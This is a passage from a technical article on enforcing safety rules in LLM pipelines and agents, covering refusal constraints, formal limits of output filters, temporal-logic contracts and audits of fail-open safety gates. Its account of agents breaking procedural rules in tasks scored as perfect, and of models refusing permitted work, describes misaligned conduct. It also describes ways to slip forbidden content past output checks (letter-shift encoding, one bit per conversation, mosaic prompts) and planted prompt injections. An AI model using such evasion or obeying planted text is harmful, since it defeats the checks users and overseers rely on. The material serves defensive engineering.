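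A request classifier can't prevent this kind of harm. Deleting old files is a legitimate request, so h would return false, and the danger lies in what the agent does next. Wan and colleagues respond with LCO (LLM-based Constraint Optimization), which generates constraints for each task at run time:

1. A model reads the task and writes three to five specific safety constraints, such as "do not delete protected files". LCO adds them to the task.
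2. The agent's model produces several candidate outputs or actions.
3. A toxicity-scoring service or GPT-4o rates how safe each candidate is.
4. A model combines the best candidates into new ones and rewrites the worst.
5. GPT-4o ranks all the candidates and selects one. If every candidate violates the constraints, LCO rejects them all and halts.

In DSPy's terms, this is `BestOfN` with generated constraints, a search between attempts, and a program that fails closed. The constraints are still only prompt text plus a model's judgment. The printed algorithm always returns an output and has no separate step for halting, so the halt seems to depend on the final ranking.

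LCO reduced unsafe behavior in the simulated tool tasks on all four models tested. The rate fell from 22.2% to 7.0% on GPT-4 and from 33.1% to 6.3% on Llama-3.1-405B. The size of the effect is uncertain because a second table gives LCO's rate as 0.7% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on GPT-3.5 instead of 7.0%, although the other results in those rows are identical. GPT-4 also judged which runs were unsafe, and its successor GPT-4o helped choose the actions, so some of the improvement may arise because the two models tend to classify the same actions as safe.

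The tweet results were more mixed. Without protection, toxicity rose over the rounds in 76% of GPT-4's runs, and with LCO it rose in 37%. If toxicity had no trend, it would rise in about half of runs. But a much simpler method called Goal Priority, a prompt that puts safety ahead of the task, did better than LCO on GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-72B. The results also depended on which model wrote the constraints. For a GPT-3.5 agent, toxicity rose in 36% of runs with constraints from Llama-3.1-405B and in 52% with constraints from Qwen2.5-72B, hardly better than the 56% without constraints.

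The search also takes more computation and time. With three candidates, the setting that Wan and colleagues recommend, the average task needed 24.4 model calls instead of 4.6 and took 9.3 seconds instead of 2.6. A developer who already knows the rule about protected files can enforce it more reliably and with less computation by denying the agent permission to delete them. Generated constraints are most useful for risks that the developer didn't foresee.

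### Refusal as two bounds in fine-tuning

A search found no published tests of DSPy assertions as refusal rules, and no one seems to have published error rates for the three designs above. The closest match is the original paper by Singhvi and colleagues, but none of its four tasks involves harmful requests. *CorrectGuard* and the DSPy work by Lemos and colleagues cover classifiers, which can supply h, but they don't measure how often a compiled pipeline with a refusal constraint refuses correctly.

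The two-sided condition does appear in work on fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights instead of its prompt. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, write it as two bounds on the probability that the model gives a standard refusal:

P(refusal | x) ≥ ε_U for every harmful prompt x

P(refusal | x) ≤ ε_H for every harmless prompt x

Training keeps the model's answers to ordinary instructions as close as possible to those of a helpful reference model within these bounds. The first bound corresponds to rule 1 and the second to rule 2. In practice, Hounie and colleagues apply the bounds to the average log-probability per token of the refusal, because the probability of a whole sentence is too small to work with reliably.

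The constraints are pointwise, so each prompt must satisfy its own bound. Earlier methods mostly constrained the average over all prompts, which lets easy prompts make up for hard ones, as in a compiler's metric. Pointwise constraints also give each prompt its own weight in training, instead of the equal weights that an average constraint gives. A prompt's weight rises while it violates its bound and falls once it satisfies it. A relaxed version lets individual prompts miss their bounds for a penalty that the developer sets, which prevents a few mislabeled prompts from dominating the training.

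For the safety experiment, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, a public dataset, and covered violence, financial and property crime, and privacy violations. The team kept only examples that more than two annotators had labeled, all in agreement. These are some of the results:

| Training method | Refusals of harmful prompts | Win rate against the starting model on ordinary instructions |
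|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Average constraint, loose | 39.7% | 49.6% |
| Average constraint, strict | 100.0% | 41.2% |
| Pointwise constraints | 99.8% | 45.0% |
| Relaxed pointwise, most permissive | 21.0% | 49.9% |

The win rates are based on GPT-5.1's judgments and corrected for answer length. With pointwise constraints, the model refused almost every harmful prompt and lost about five percentage points in helpfulness, compared with almost nine under the strict average constraint. With the permissive version, the model stayed as helpful as before but answered most of the harmful prompts.

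The results on the hardest prompts may be the better evidence for the method. Among the worst 5% of test examples, the average violation was 0.09 with pointwise constraints and 0.31 with average ones. The 3.8-point gap in win rates has no reported margin of error, and the results for the strict average constraint differ between tables. In one table, 96.4% of responses to a second set of harmful prompts were harmless under that constraint. In another, the figure is 78%, with a margin of 30 points.

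The tables give no refusal rate for harmless prompts, so they don't directly show whether the second bound prevented over-refusal. The drop in win rate could come partly from refusing ordinary instructions and partly from worse answers.

The refusal detector is also crude. It counts a response as a refusal if it begins with one of four phrases, including "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". It would miss a reply that starts with "I can't" and count one that says "I'm sorry to hear that" and then helps. The method trains the model to produce standard refusals, so the detector probably works well on that model, but it may undercount refusals by models that word them differently. A separate classifier supports the main result. On the second set of prompts, it classified 96.6% of the pointwise model's responses as harmless, compared with 29.9% for the starting model.

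Another experiment by Hounie and colleagues comes closer to a typed refusal. A small model had to choose between answering directly, calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and saying it couldn't help. With average constraints, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 87 on requests it couldn't fulfill, but only 60 on those that needed a follow-up question. With pointwise constraints, the scores were 79 and 77. A developer who adds a refusal type could see a similar imbalance, with the model using the new type where it should have asked for more information.

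The method also failed in some settings. On pairs of preferred and rejected responses, it ranked 5% more training pairs correctly than a standard alternative, but no more test pairs. When Hounie and colleagues trained on a different safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, pointwise constraints changed the model's probabilities on the training examples, but the results on held-out examples were almost identical to those of the other methods. They built the BeaverTails set because of this failure, and the 99.8% comes from examples with unanimous labels in three categories. A condition with a disputed boundary, such as who counts as a private person, would probably be harder to learn from examples.

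## Safety behavior that output checks miss

The refusal designs in the previous section check one request or one reply at a time, and they classify each reply as an answer or a refusal. Better classifiers would improve these designs, but any check of this form misses some unsafe behavior. A reply can contain forbidden content in a disguised form, or be harmful only when a particular person receives it. Sometimes the right reply is partial help, which is neither a full answer nor a refusal. An agent can also cause harm through a series of steps that are each permitted.

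### The same content in endless forms

A developer who wants to keep street addresses out of replies might start with a pattern:

```python
import re

def no_address(args, pred):
    pattern = r"\d+ \w+ (Street|Road|Avenue)"
    return 0.0 if re.search(pattern, pred.text) else 1.0
```

A pattern written to block street addresses in the output may catch "14 Elm Street" but miss "14 Elm St.", "number fourteen, Elm Street", or directions such as "the second house past the church". More patterns would catch more of these, but a user can ask the model to shift every letter one place along the alphabet. The reply then contains "14 Fmn Tusffu", which the user can decode in seconds.

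A model judge can do better because it responds to the text's meaning. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give two arguments that even filters that judge meaning have formal limits. The filters they study pass a permitted text unchanged and replace any other text with a permitted one, such as a fixed refusal.

Output checks can miss harmful programs in a model's replies. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Some programs behave like malware and others don't, so no filter can classify every possible program correctly. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, or to real models, which have bounded inputs and outputs. But virus detection shows that the problem is also hard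 in practice, especially when programs are written to evade it.

The other argument covers text of any kind, up to a fixed length. It makes three assumptions:

- If a text is forbidden, an encoded version is forbidden too whenever the recipient can decode it.
- The model can apply any reversible encoding that the user describes.
- The filter sees only the output and doesn't know which decoding the user has in mind.

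Suppose a filter must block forbidden text in any reversible encoding, and that it permits some text x and forbids some text y. Some reversible encoding turns y into x, so x may be an encoded y, and the filter must block it too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so the filter has to block everything or nothing.

#### What the theorem means for approximate checks

The proof allows any encoding, including one that turns a page of dangerous instructions into "Have a nice day". To decode that greeting, a user would need a codebook that already contained the instructions. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker needs an encoding that works without advance knowledge of the output, such as a cipher. A check can often catch ciphers by rejecting any reply that isn't readable text in the expected language, though it will also block some legitimate data. A user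 could get around this check, for instance by having the first letters of ordinary sentences spell out the secret, but each reply would then carry much less information.

The second assumption was doubtful in 2023, when models often made mistakes with such transformations. Glukhov and colleagues expected tools such as code interpreters to solve this problem, and many agents now have such tools.

The third assumption fails when a check reads the request along with the reply, since the request may contain the instruction to encode, so the strict result does not cover such a check. The first argument still applies, because a request can include a program whose result nobody knows until it runs.

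The theorem is about perfect filters. A model-judged check makes errors anyway, and the theorem doesn't set a minimum for its error rate. A judge that catches nine in ten harmful replies on ordinary traffic is still useful, but that rate probably won't hold against people trying to get past the judge, because they can try different encodings until one works. A developer should therefore measure the judge's catch rate separately on disguised content.

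Glukhov and colleagues propose treating this as a security problem. One option is to allow only outputs from an approved list, as a `Literal` type in DSPy does for a single field. But even a list of two values can leak forbidden text. A user could have the model convert the text into bits and ask for one bit per conversation, with "low" for 0 and "high" for 1. A 30-character address would take 240 requests at eight bits per character. The attack works only if the model follows such instructions reliably and the system accepts them, and the requests would probably stand out in the logs.

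Access control is stronger than output checks. If the pipeline can't retrieve home addresses on behalf of a particular user, that user can't extract them in any encoding, unless the model learned them in training.

### Harm that depends on context

Some replies are safe to give to one person and dangerous to give to another. A school's payroll office may routinely need a former teacher's address, but giving the same address to someone who is stalking her is dangerous. The two replies may be identical, so no check that uses only the reply's text can distinguish them.

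A user's earlier requests can matter as much as the user's identity. Glukhov and colleagues describe "mosaic prompts", in which someone requests the parts of a harmful whole in separate conversations. For example, a user might request an email that asks the recipient to download an attachment, a function that records keystrokes in a file, and a function that emails a file to a server. Each part has ordinary uses, but together they make spyware. The attack works only if the user knows how to combine the parts or can learn how from the model, so the practical risk varies by case.

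The purpose of a request is even harder to establish. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, compares two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise, and the other sounds slightly more like a plan. OpenAI's o3 model answered the first in full and refused the second. The wording of the request wouldn't have misled a check that saw only the reply, but such a check couldn't have told whether the user was a licensed professional.

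The natural remedy is to give the check more context, for example by passing the conversation history or the user's role to the wrapped call as an input. How much this helps depends on the kind of context:

| Context | What it can reveal | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns in the conversation | A harmful task split across turns, or an instruction to encode the reply | Parts that the user requested elsewhere |
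| The account's past conversations | Parts requested on other days | Parts requested from another account or another company's model |
| The user's role, from the login system | Whether this user may see this record | What the user will do with it |
| The purpose that the user states | What the user claims | Whether the claim is true |

The user's role is the most useful of these for a hard constraint, because code can compare it with a list of permissions. Checking a conversation history usually requires a model judge, and a long history gives planted text more chances to mislead the judge. Glukhov and colleagues also expect mosaic attacks to work against filters that combine several sources of information.

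#### When the context is missing

A check that depends on a lookup also needs a rule for when the lookup fails. If a database of protected people times out, the timeout doesn't show that a person is unprotected. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), a method for specifying the behavior of business agents, gives each required piece of evidence one of four statuses: resolved, empty match (the lookup worked but found nothing), lookup error or stale. If any required item isn't resolved, the agent must name the missing item and either abstain or pass the decision to a person.

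For home addresses, the rule might look like this:

```python
def address_decision(user, person, privacy_records):
    record = privacy_records.lookup(person)
    if record.status != "resolved":
        return "abstain"
    return "answer" if user in record.allowed_users else "refuse"
```

A simpler pipeline might search a list of protected people and give out a person's address if it found no match. If the search failed and returned an empty list, the pipeline would give out the address without raising an error.

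### When the right reply is partial help

Many requests are safe to answer at one level of detail and dangerous at another. Someone who asks how car thieves work may only want to protect a car. OpenAI's revised policy, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, allows a broad overview of commonly known methods in this case. The test is whether the reply would make harm materially easier. The earlier policy was to refuse requests that sought instructions for wrongdoing or closely resembled such requests.

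To train models for this, OpenAI replaced the choice between answering and refusing with three kinds of reply:

- **Direct answer:** the model answers a harmless request in full.
- **Safe completion:** the model gives general guidance and leaves out the details that would make it dangerous.
- **Refusal with redirection:** the model declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

The model first learns from examples of these replies, which another model writes after reading the relevant safety policy. Reinforcement learning follows, in which each reply earns a reward of:

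r = h × s

Here s is a safety score from 0 (a serious violation) to 1 (full compliance), and h is a helpfulness score, also from 0 to 1. A reply can get a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. A seriously unsafe reply scores 0 overall however helpful it is, and a bare refusal scores low because it doesn't help.

#### The comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models had the same architecture and training data apart from the safety training. The other pair was two released models, o3 (trained to refuse) and GPT-5 Thinking (trained on safe completions), which also differ in many other ways. Each model gave four replies to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious and graded the replies.

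In the controlled pair, the model trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on the others. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 on safety, by nine percentage points on dual-use requests and ten on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, the model trained on safe completions was also slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use requests, and more helpful on malicious requests by over a full point on a scale from 1 to 4.

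That last gain partly reflects the scale. A hard refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety information scores 2, so a model gains a point just by adding that information. The average also covers only replies that the grader judged safe, so the two models' scores come from partly different sets of replies.

Human reviewers provide a check on the automatic grades. Three to five people compared the replies to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

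| Model | Replies rated safe | Share of comparisons in which its reply was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers' results suggest that the gain in helpfulness is real and that safety didn't decline on these prompts. However, OpenAI ran the study on its own models, and the prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT use, so the results are weaker evidence of how the models handle determined attackers.

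The failures also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A check that returns only pass or fail would count all these failures equally.

#### How a yes-or-no refusal rule scores partial help

The metric in the previous section, `desk_metric`, gives full marks to any refusal of a request labeled harmful and zero to any answer. A dual-use request fits neither label well. Here is how the metric would score three replies, with made-up values for the quality of each answer, alongside a reward like OpenAI's:

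| Reply to a dual-use request | `desk_metric` if the label is harmful | `desk_metric` if the label is harmless | Safety × helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail | 0 | 1.0 | 0 × 1.0 = 0 |
| General guidance | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 |

General guidance never gets the highest score from `desk_metric`. When a request is labeled harmful, general guidance scores the same as the full dangerous answer, so an optimizer would steer the pipeline toward refusing. It scores lower than the full answer when the request is labeled harmless. Similarly, the run-time check replaces the guidance with the fixed refusal whenever the classifier flags the request.

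The developer can add "partial" to the values that `kind` allows, but that only labels the reply. A model could write "partial" and still give every detail. Deciding whether the text is safe requires a judge, so this fix has the same weaknesses as any other check on meaning.

Multiplying the two scores can also rank a reply with a minor violation above a safe one. Suppose a borderline reply scores 0.7 for safety and 1.0 for helpfulness. Its product is 0.7, higher than the safe guidance's 0.6. OpenAI's safety score has such intermediate values for minor violations. If even a minor violation is unacceptable, the safety score should be either 0 or 1, and the developer should still reject candidate prompts that break the rule before comparing averages.

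Song's behavior contracts handle partial help by listing acceptable outcomes, such as a full resolution, a qualified abstention or a transfer to a person. Any one of them satisfies the contract. Song also distinguishes three kinds of incomplete reply. An agent abstains when it lacks evidence, escalates when a person should decide, and asks for clarification when the request is ambiguous. If all three counted as refusals, a developer couldn't tell from a high refusal rate whether to fix the data, the rules or the request form.

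A run must satisfy both the checks in code and the model-judged ones to pass. If a judge can't reach a verdict, Song counts the case as a failure for rules about safety or abstention, but leaves it out of the statistics for rules about quality. The method is so far a design proposal, since Song illustrates it with two case studies and reports no controlled experiment.

### Harm from a series of permitted steps

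The checks so far apply to what a model writes. Agents also act by calling tools, and a run can go wrong even if every call is acceptable. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) describe a research system in which two agents were stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days, which led to a $47,000 bill. They propose giving each run a budget for tokens, calls, money and time, which code can check by counting.

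Other rules depend on the order of the calls. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives the examples of an agent that may issue refunds only after checking the refund policy, and another that must not change a customer's file after a money-laundering check. A run that breaks either rule can contain the same calls as one that follows it, in a different order, so checking each call separately can't tell the runs apart.

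Such violations seem to be common even in successful runs. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a tool that extracts rules from an agent's prompt and checks recorded runs against them. The runs came from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that scores only the final state of the database. According to Xiao and colleagues, the tool found a broken procedural rule in 83% of the Claude runs with a perfect score.

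Xiao and colleagues found an even wider gap with their own rules. Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it broke a rule at least once on every one of those tasks. Most of the gap came from a minor rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed four times without a violation rose to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

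#### Contracts in temporal logic

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, a 2026 position paper, argues that the unit of safety should be the whole run with checkable evidence, not the model. Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, applies a version of this idea by checking the sequence of tool calls against contracts. Each contract has an assumption, which states what the agent's environment must provide, such as valid authorization data, and a guarantee, which states what the agent must do when the assumption holds.

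Both parts are formulas in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false statements:

- G p: p is true at every step.
- F p: p is true now or at some later step.
- X p: p is true at the next step.
- p U q: q eventually becomes true, and p is true at every step before that.

The basic statements are tests in code that can check which tool the agent called, whether an argument matches a pattern, how large an amount is, or how many calls the agent has made.

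One of ContrAgent's examples requires approval before any refund and limits each refund to $42. In simplified notation, the rule is:

(¬refund U approved) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42)

The first half says that no refund may happen until an approval has. The second says that whenever a refund happens, its amount is at most $42. Here is how the rule applies to a run:

| Proposed step | Approval so far | Result |
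|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | No | Allowed |
| Refund $30 | No | Blocked because there is no approval |
| Obtain approval | Yes | Allowed |
| Refund $50 | Yes | Blocked because it exceeds $42 |
| Refund $40 | Yes | Allowed |

ContrAgent turns each formula into a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads the steps. For this rule, the machine only tracks whether approval has occurred, so a check takes no longer at step 1,000 than at step 10. ContrAgent blocks a call that breaks a rule before the tool runs and sends the model the reason, much as `Suggest` passes a message to a retry. A contract can also send the call to a person or substitute a safer call.

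If `approved` is true as soon as the agent calls the approval tool, the agent can issue a refund even when the request was denied. The test should therefore check the tool's result.

Some rules require a later action, such as a confirmation after every refund. No call can permanently break this rule while the run continues, because the agent could still send the confirmation. ContrAgent keeps the obligation open, reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the confirmation never comes. This is weaker than blocking, because the refund has already gone through.

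#### How well ContrAgent works

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, where agents in seven customer-service domains must follow written procedures. Some tasks are permitted and others forbidden. These are the average results with the gemini-2.5-flash model:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
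| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 seconds |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 seconds |

The prompt and the second model blocked most forbidden tasks, but they also stopped many permitted ones. The prompt did worse as procedures grew longer. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18% of what was permitted, while the agent with ContrAgent completed all of it. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, down from 94%. ContrAgent still blocked 98%, though the weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks.

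Despite the 98% figure, when Xiao and colleagues applied the contracts to 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from many models, the contracts caught only about 75%. Better detection of individual events barely changed this, so most of the missed runs seem to have broken rules that no contract expressed. Xiao and Liu work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of its open-source software, so an independent test would be valuable.

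Another test used recorded prompt-injection attacks, with the planted text in emails or search results. ContrAgent blocked tool calls whose target came from such sources and wasn't part of the task. Across 22 models, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. The contracts used the benchmark's list of legitimate targets for each task, which a developer may not have for live requests. In 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only changed the agent's reply. Xiao and colleagues therefore say that harm in free text needs a separate check.

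### Hard and soft rules over a session

ContrAgent's contracts treat any permanent violation as a failure. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, proposes a framework that tolerates some violations if the agent recovers from them. A contract contains:

- preconditions that must hold before the agent starts
- hard and soft invariants, which are rules about the agent's state
- hard and soft governance rules, which restrict its actions
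- recovery steps for violations of soft rules

"Never reveal personal data" would be a hard invariant, and "keep a professional tone" would be a soft one. The two differ in the same way as `Assert` and `Suggest`, but they apply to a whole session.

Since models are random, Bhardwaj defines compliance as a probability. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies a contract over a session of T steps if two statements hold:

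1. With probability at least p, the agent obeys every hard rule at every step.
2. With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules that the agent obeys falls below 1 − δ, it returns to that level within k steps.

Suppose a contract has ten soft rules, with δ = 0.1 and k = 2. The agent may break one soft rule at any time. If it breaks two at once, it has two steps to get back to breaking at most one.

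Recovery makes a large difference over long sessions. If an agent complies with probability q at each step, independently, it gets through T steps without a violation with probability qᵀ. For q = 0.99 and T = 100, that is only about 37%. If recovery succeeds with probability r after each violation, the chance that the agent recovers from all of them is at least:

1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r)

With r = 0.95, this gives 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95.

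But this calculation applies only to soft rules. An agent that obeys a hard rule 99% of the time at each step has a 37% chance of obeying it throughout a 100-step session. To raise that chance to 99%, it could break the rule only about once in 10,000 steps. Few prompts are likely to achieve that, so a hard rule needs code that blocks the violating action.

Bhardwaj's experiment measured compliance more than enforcement. Across 1,980 sessions with seven models, agents under contract complied with hard constraints 88% to 100% of the time, and recovery success rates ranged from 17% to 100%. The monitor recorded violations of hard rules but didn't repair them. It also detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session, but this doesn't show that the contracts made violations rarer.

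The comparison with agents that had no contract is also hard to interpret. Only the agents under contract saw the rules in their prompts, so the test can't separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of stating the rules. GPT-4o-mini judged all 12 rules in one call per turn, so the results include its errors. The reported overhead of under 10 milliseconds per action presumably excludes that call.

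A second model from the same family may also be a weaker safeguard than it looks. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested pairs of agents in which one hands its work to the other, and scored them with code. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks that at least one failed. If each agent failed 10% of all tasks, both would fail on about 9.5% of tasks at this overlap, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

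Some of that overlap could come from the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between failures, which suggests that shared weaknesses matter too. This gives developers some reason to run a model-judged safety check on a different model from the one it checks, although the agents in this study weren't judges.

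### Why actions are easier to check than text

A refund happens only when the program sends an amount to the payment system. The amount is a number in a named field, so the check doesn't have to recognize paraphrases. The model also can't evade the check by encoding the amount, because either the call would fail or the check would read the same number as the payment system. Glukhov and colleagues' theorem applies only when the recipient uses a decoding method that the filter lacks, but a payment system reads the field in one known way.

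There is still a numerical version of the mosaic attack. The rule above would allow two refunds of $40, although the total is nearly twice the limit. Code can prevent this by keeping a running total:

```python
class RefundGuard:
    def __init__(self, limit):
        self.limit = limit
        self.total = 0
        self.approved = False

    def before_refund(self, amount):
        if not self.approved:
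            raise RuntimeError("The refund needs approval first")
        if amount <= 0 or self.total + amount > self.limit:
            raise RuntimeError("The refund is outside the limit")
        self.total += amount
```

The developer calls `before_refund` inside the refund tool, so the agent can't skip it, and sets `approved` only when the approval system confirms. If the guard lasts for only one conversation, a customer can start another and get a second refund, so the developer should store the refund total with the customer's account.

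Checks on actions lose this advantage when a tool accepts free text or code. A model still has to judge the text of an email, for instance. If a tool runs Python or shell commands, its argument is a program, so Rice's theorem is relevant again. A list of forbidden commands also has the same weakness as the address pattern. Replacing a general tool with a narrow one, such as `issue_refund(order, amount)`, makes the rule much easier to enforce than any list of forbidden commands would.

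## Judging the checks in a finished program

A refund guard with a running total is easy to inspect because the rule and the code that enforces it are in one small class. A finished pipeline may have dozens of checks spread across many model calls, and the developer has to decide whether they are enough. Reading the code shows which checks exist, but not which ones are missing.

Weng and colleagues, who defined the assurance levels, designed their study around this problem. They examined 496 call sites, the places where a program calls a model, in 40 popular open-source agents totaling 13.4 million lines of code. At each site, they compared the constraints the program enforced with those it needed.

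### Deriving requirements without the code

The full set of constraints around a model call is its contract. It covers what must be true before the call, what the prompt must state, and what the program must verify before it uses the reply. Four AI agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, reconstructed and compared the contracts in separate contexts:

1. A specification agent read the code and described the call's job: what it receives, what it produces and where the result goes. Every statement had to stay true even if a developer replaced the current prompt, parser and checks.
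2. A derivation agent saw only this description. It listed the ways in which the call could fail and wrote the expected contract, the constraints that would prevent those failures.
3. An extraction agent saw the code but not the expected contract. It listed every constraint that the program actually implemented.
4. A comparison agent received the description and both contracts, and gave each expected constraint a verdict.

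Weng and colleagues kept the agents apart because an analyst who reads the code first tends to repeat its omissions. They also kept the expected contract small. The derivation agent could include a constraint only if it could describe a failure that would happen without it. The constraint also had to allow every legitimate output and cover something the others didn't. This produced a median of four constraints for each job that a call performs.

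Three of the researchers reviewed the agents' work and made 17,428 judgments. Two of them labeled each item independently, and the third settled their 604 disagreements. They reviewed most steps in full and random samples from the two largest. They also corrected errors and added what the agents had missed. When they judged the expected contracts, they couldn't see the code either.

### Many checks, few complete contracts

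Counting checks makes the programs look better protected than they are. Although 82% of call sites have code checks both before and after the call, only 26 of the 492 sites with a usable expected contract (5.3%) satisfy all of it, and the median site satisfies a third of its contract.

The 5.3% sounds worse than it is, because one shortfall is enough to fail a whole contract. If a program met each of four constraints 37% of the time, independently, it would meet all four only about 1.9% of the time (0.37⁴). The verdicts on individual constraints are more informative:

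| Verdict | Meaning | Share of expected constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | The program enforces the constraint at the right stage, at the required assurance level and on every path | 37% |
| Partial | The program covers only some values, conditions or paths | 39% |
| Missing | Nothing in the program corresponds to the constraint | 15% |
| Conflicting | The program permits what the constraint forbids | 5% |
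| Misplaced | The program applies the constraint too late or at a weaker level | 4% |

63% of expected constraints are unmet, but in most of those cases the developer had thought of the requirement but written a check that was too narrow. For example, the coding agent SWE-agent is supposed to take one action per reply, but it enforces this only when the model uses function calls.

The share of unmet constraints is 62% before the call, 47% in the prompt and 72% after the call. The last figure is surprising, because programs use code to test 97% of the constraints they apply after the call. Those tests often check only the form of the reply, such as whether it parses. They are less likely to check its meaning, such as whether the model chose an action the program offered.

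Of the implemented constraints, 67% appear only in the prompt, as requests to the model. Code can't check some of these, such as an instruction to reason carefully. But across all the programs, 268 of the roughly 1,100 prompt-only constraints concern form, which code could check. For example, the prompt in TradingAgents, a financial analysis system, specifies at most eight market indicators with exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

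Programs protect their riskier calls only slightly better than their other calls. About 48% of model outputs can determine what the program does next or run as code, and most of those take effect without a person seeing them. At the call sites that produce such outputs, 61% of constraints are unmet, compared with 66% elsewhere.

### A refusal that counts as approval

STORM, a research system from Stanford, writes Wikipedia-like articles on topics that users enter. Before it starts, it sends the topic to a model with instructions to output "Yes." if the topic is appropriate, or "No." with the number of a reason. The code then tests whether the reply starts with "No" and approves the topic if it doesn't:

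| Reply from the model | What STORM does |
|---|---|
| "Yes." | Approves the topic |
| "No. The input violates reason 2" | Rejects the topic |
| "no" | Approves the topic |
| "I can't help with that" | Approves the topic |
| An empty reply | Approves the topic |

Models are more likely to refuse when a topic is dangerous or offensive, so the gate may be least reliable on the topics that most need screening. The same function's exception handler rejects the topic, which suggests its developers considered errors but didn't expect a reply in the wrong form.

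According to Stanford OVAL's *knowledge storm*, the page for the software package, its developers built STORM with DSPy. But in the code that Weng and colleagues print, the gate sends a handwritten prompt straight to the model, without a signature that declares the allowed outputs. The simplest repair is to test for approval instead of rejection:

```python
def topic_approved(reply):
    return reply.strip() == "Yes."
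```

This function approves only one exact reply, so it will sometimes reject a good topic because the model left out the period. A retry can usually fix that, but the function can't correct a model that wrongly answers "Yes."

### A policy check that allows the action when it fails

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has an optional feature in which a model checks each tool call against a security policy before the tool runs. The model can allow the call, deny it or refer it to the user. According to Weng and colleagues, the function that runs this check also allows the call if the model's reply is empty, if the program can't parse the reply, or if the request to the model fails. When a tool has no policy, the model judges the call against an empty one. Five of the function's six return paths allow the call.

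Two later guards in Gemini CLI would block the call if the policy check raised an exception. But when the check fails, it returns an ordinary approval, so the guards don't block the call. This is worse than the fail-open default in `Refine`, where the calling code can at least run the reward function again, because the later code in Gemini CLI can't distinguish a real approval from a failed check.

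The feature appears to be what Gemini CLI's configuration page calls Conseca, which is off by default and uses a model to "dynamically generate and enforce security policies". In the original design, described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), a model wrote the policy for each task, but ordinary code checked every proposed action against it. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy blocked all deletions and let the agent send messages only from the user's account, to work addresses, and with "urgent" in the subject line.

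In a small test of that design, the agent completed an average of 12 of 20 tasks, compared with 14 without a policy. The policy also stopped the agent from following a planted instruction to forward emails, except when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. A model can still write a bad policy, but the code that enforces the policy doesn't have to interpret a model's reply.

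Gemini CLI also has a separate set of rules that code applies without a model. According to its *Policy engine* page, the model never sees a tool that a rule denies entirely, and if a rule requires the user's approval and no user is present, the engine denies the call. The page also warns that project-level rules currently have no effect and that an underscore in a tool server's name can make rules fail silently, so a reviewer who only counted rules would include those that do nothing.

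A model-judged gate for tool calls can fail closed with very little code:

```python
def call_allowed(tool_call, policy):
    if not policy:
        return False
    try:
        verdict = judge(tool_call=tool_call, policy=policy).verdict
    except Exception:
        return False
    return verdict == "allow"
```

Only an explicit "allow" from the judge permits the tool call. If the verdict is "ask", the program can offer the user a choice, but it shouldn't run the tool while it waits. The drawback is that the tool is unavailable whenever the judge is down.

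### Which gaps matter, and what the repairs fixed

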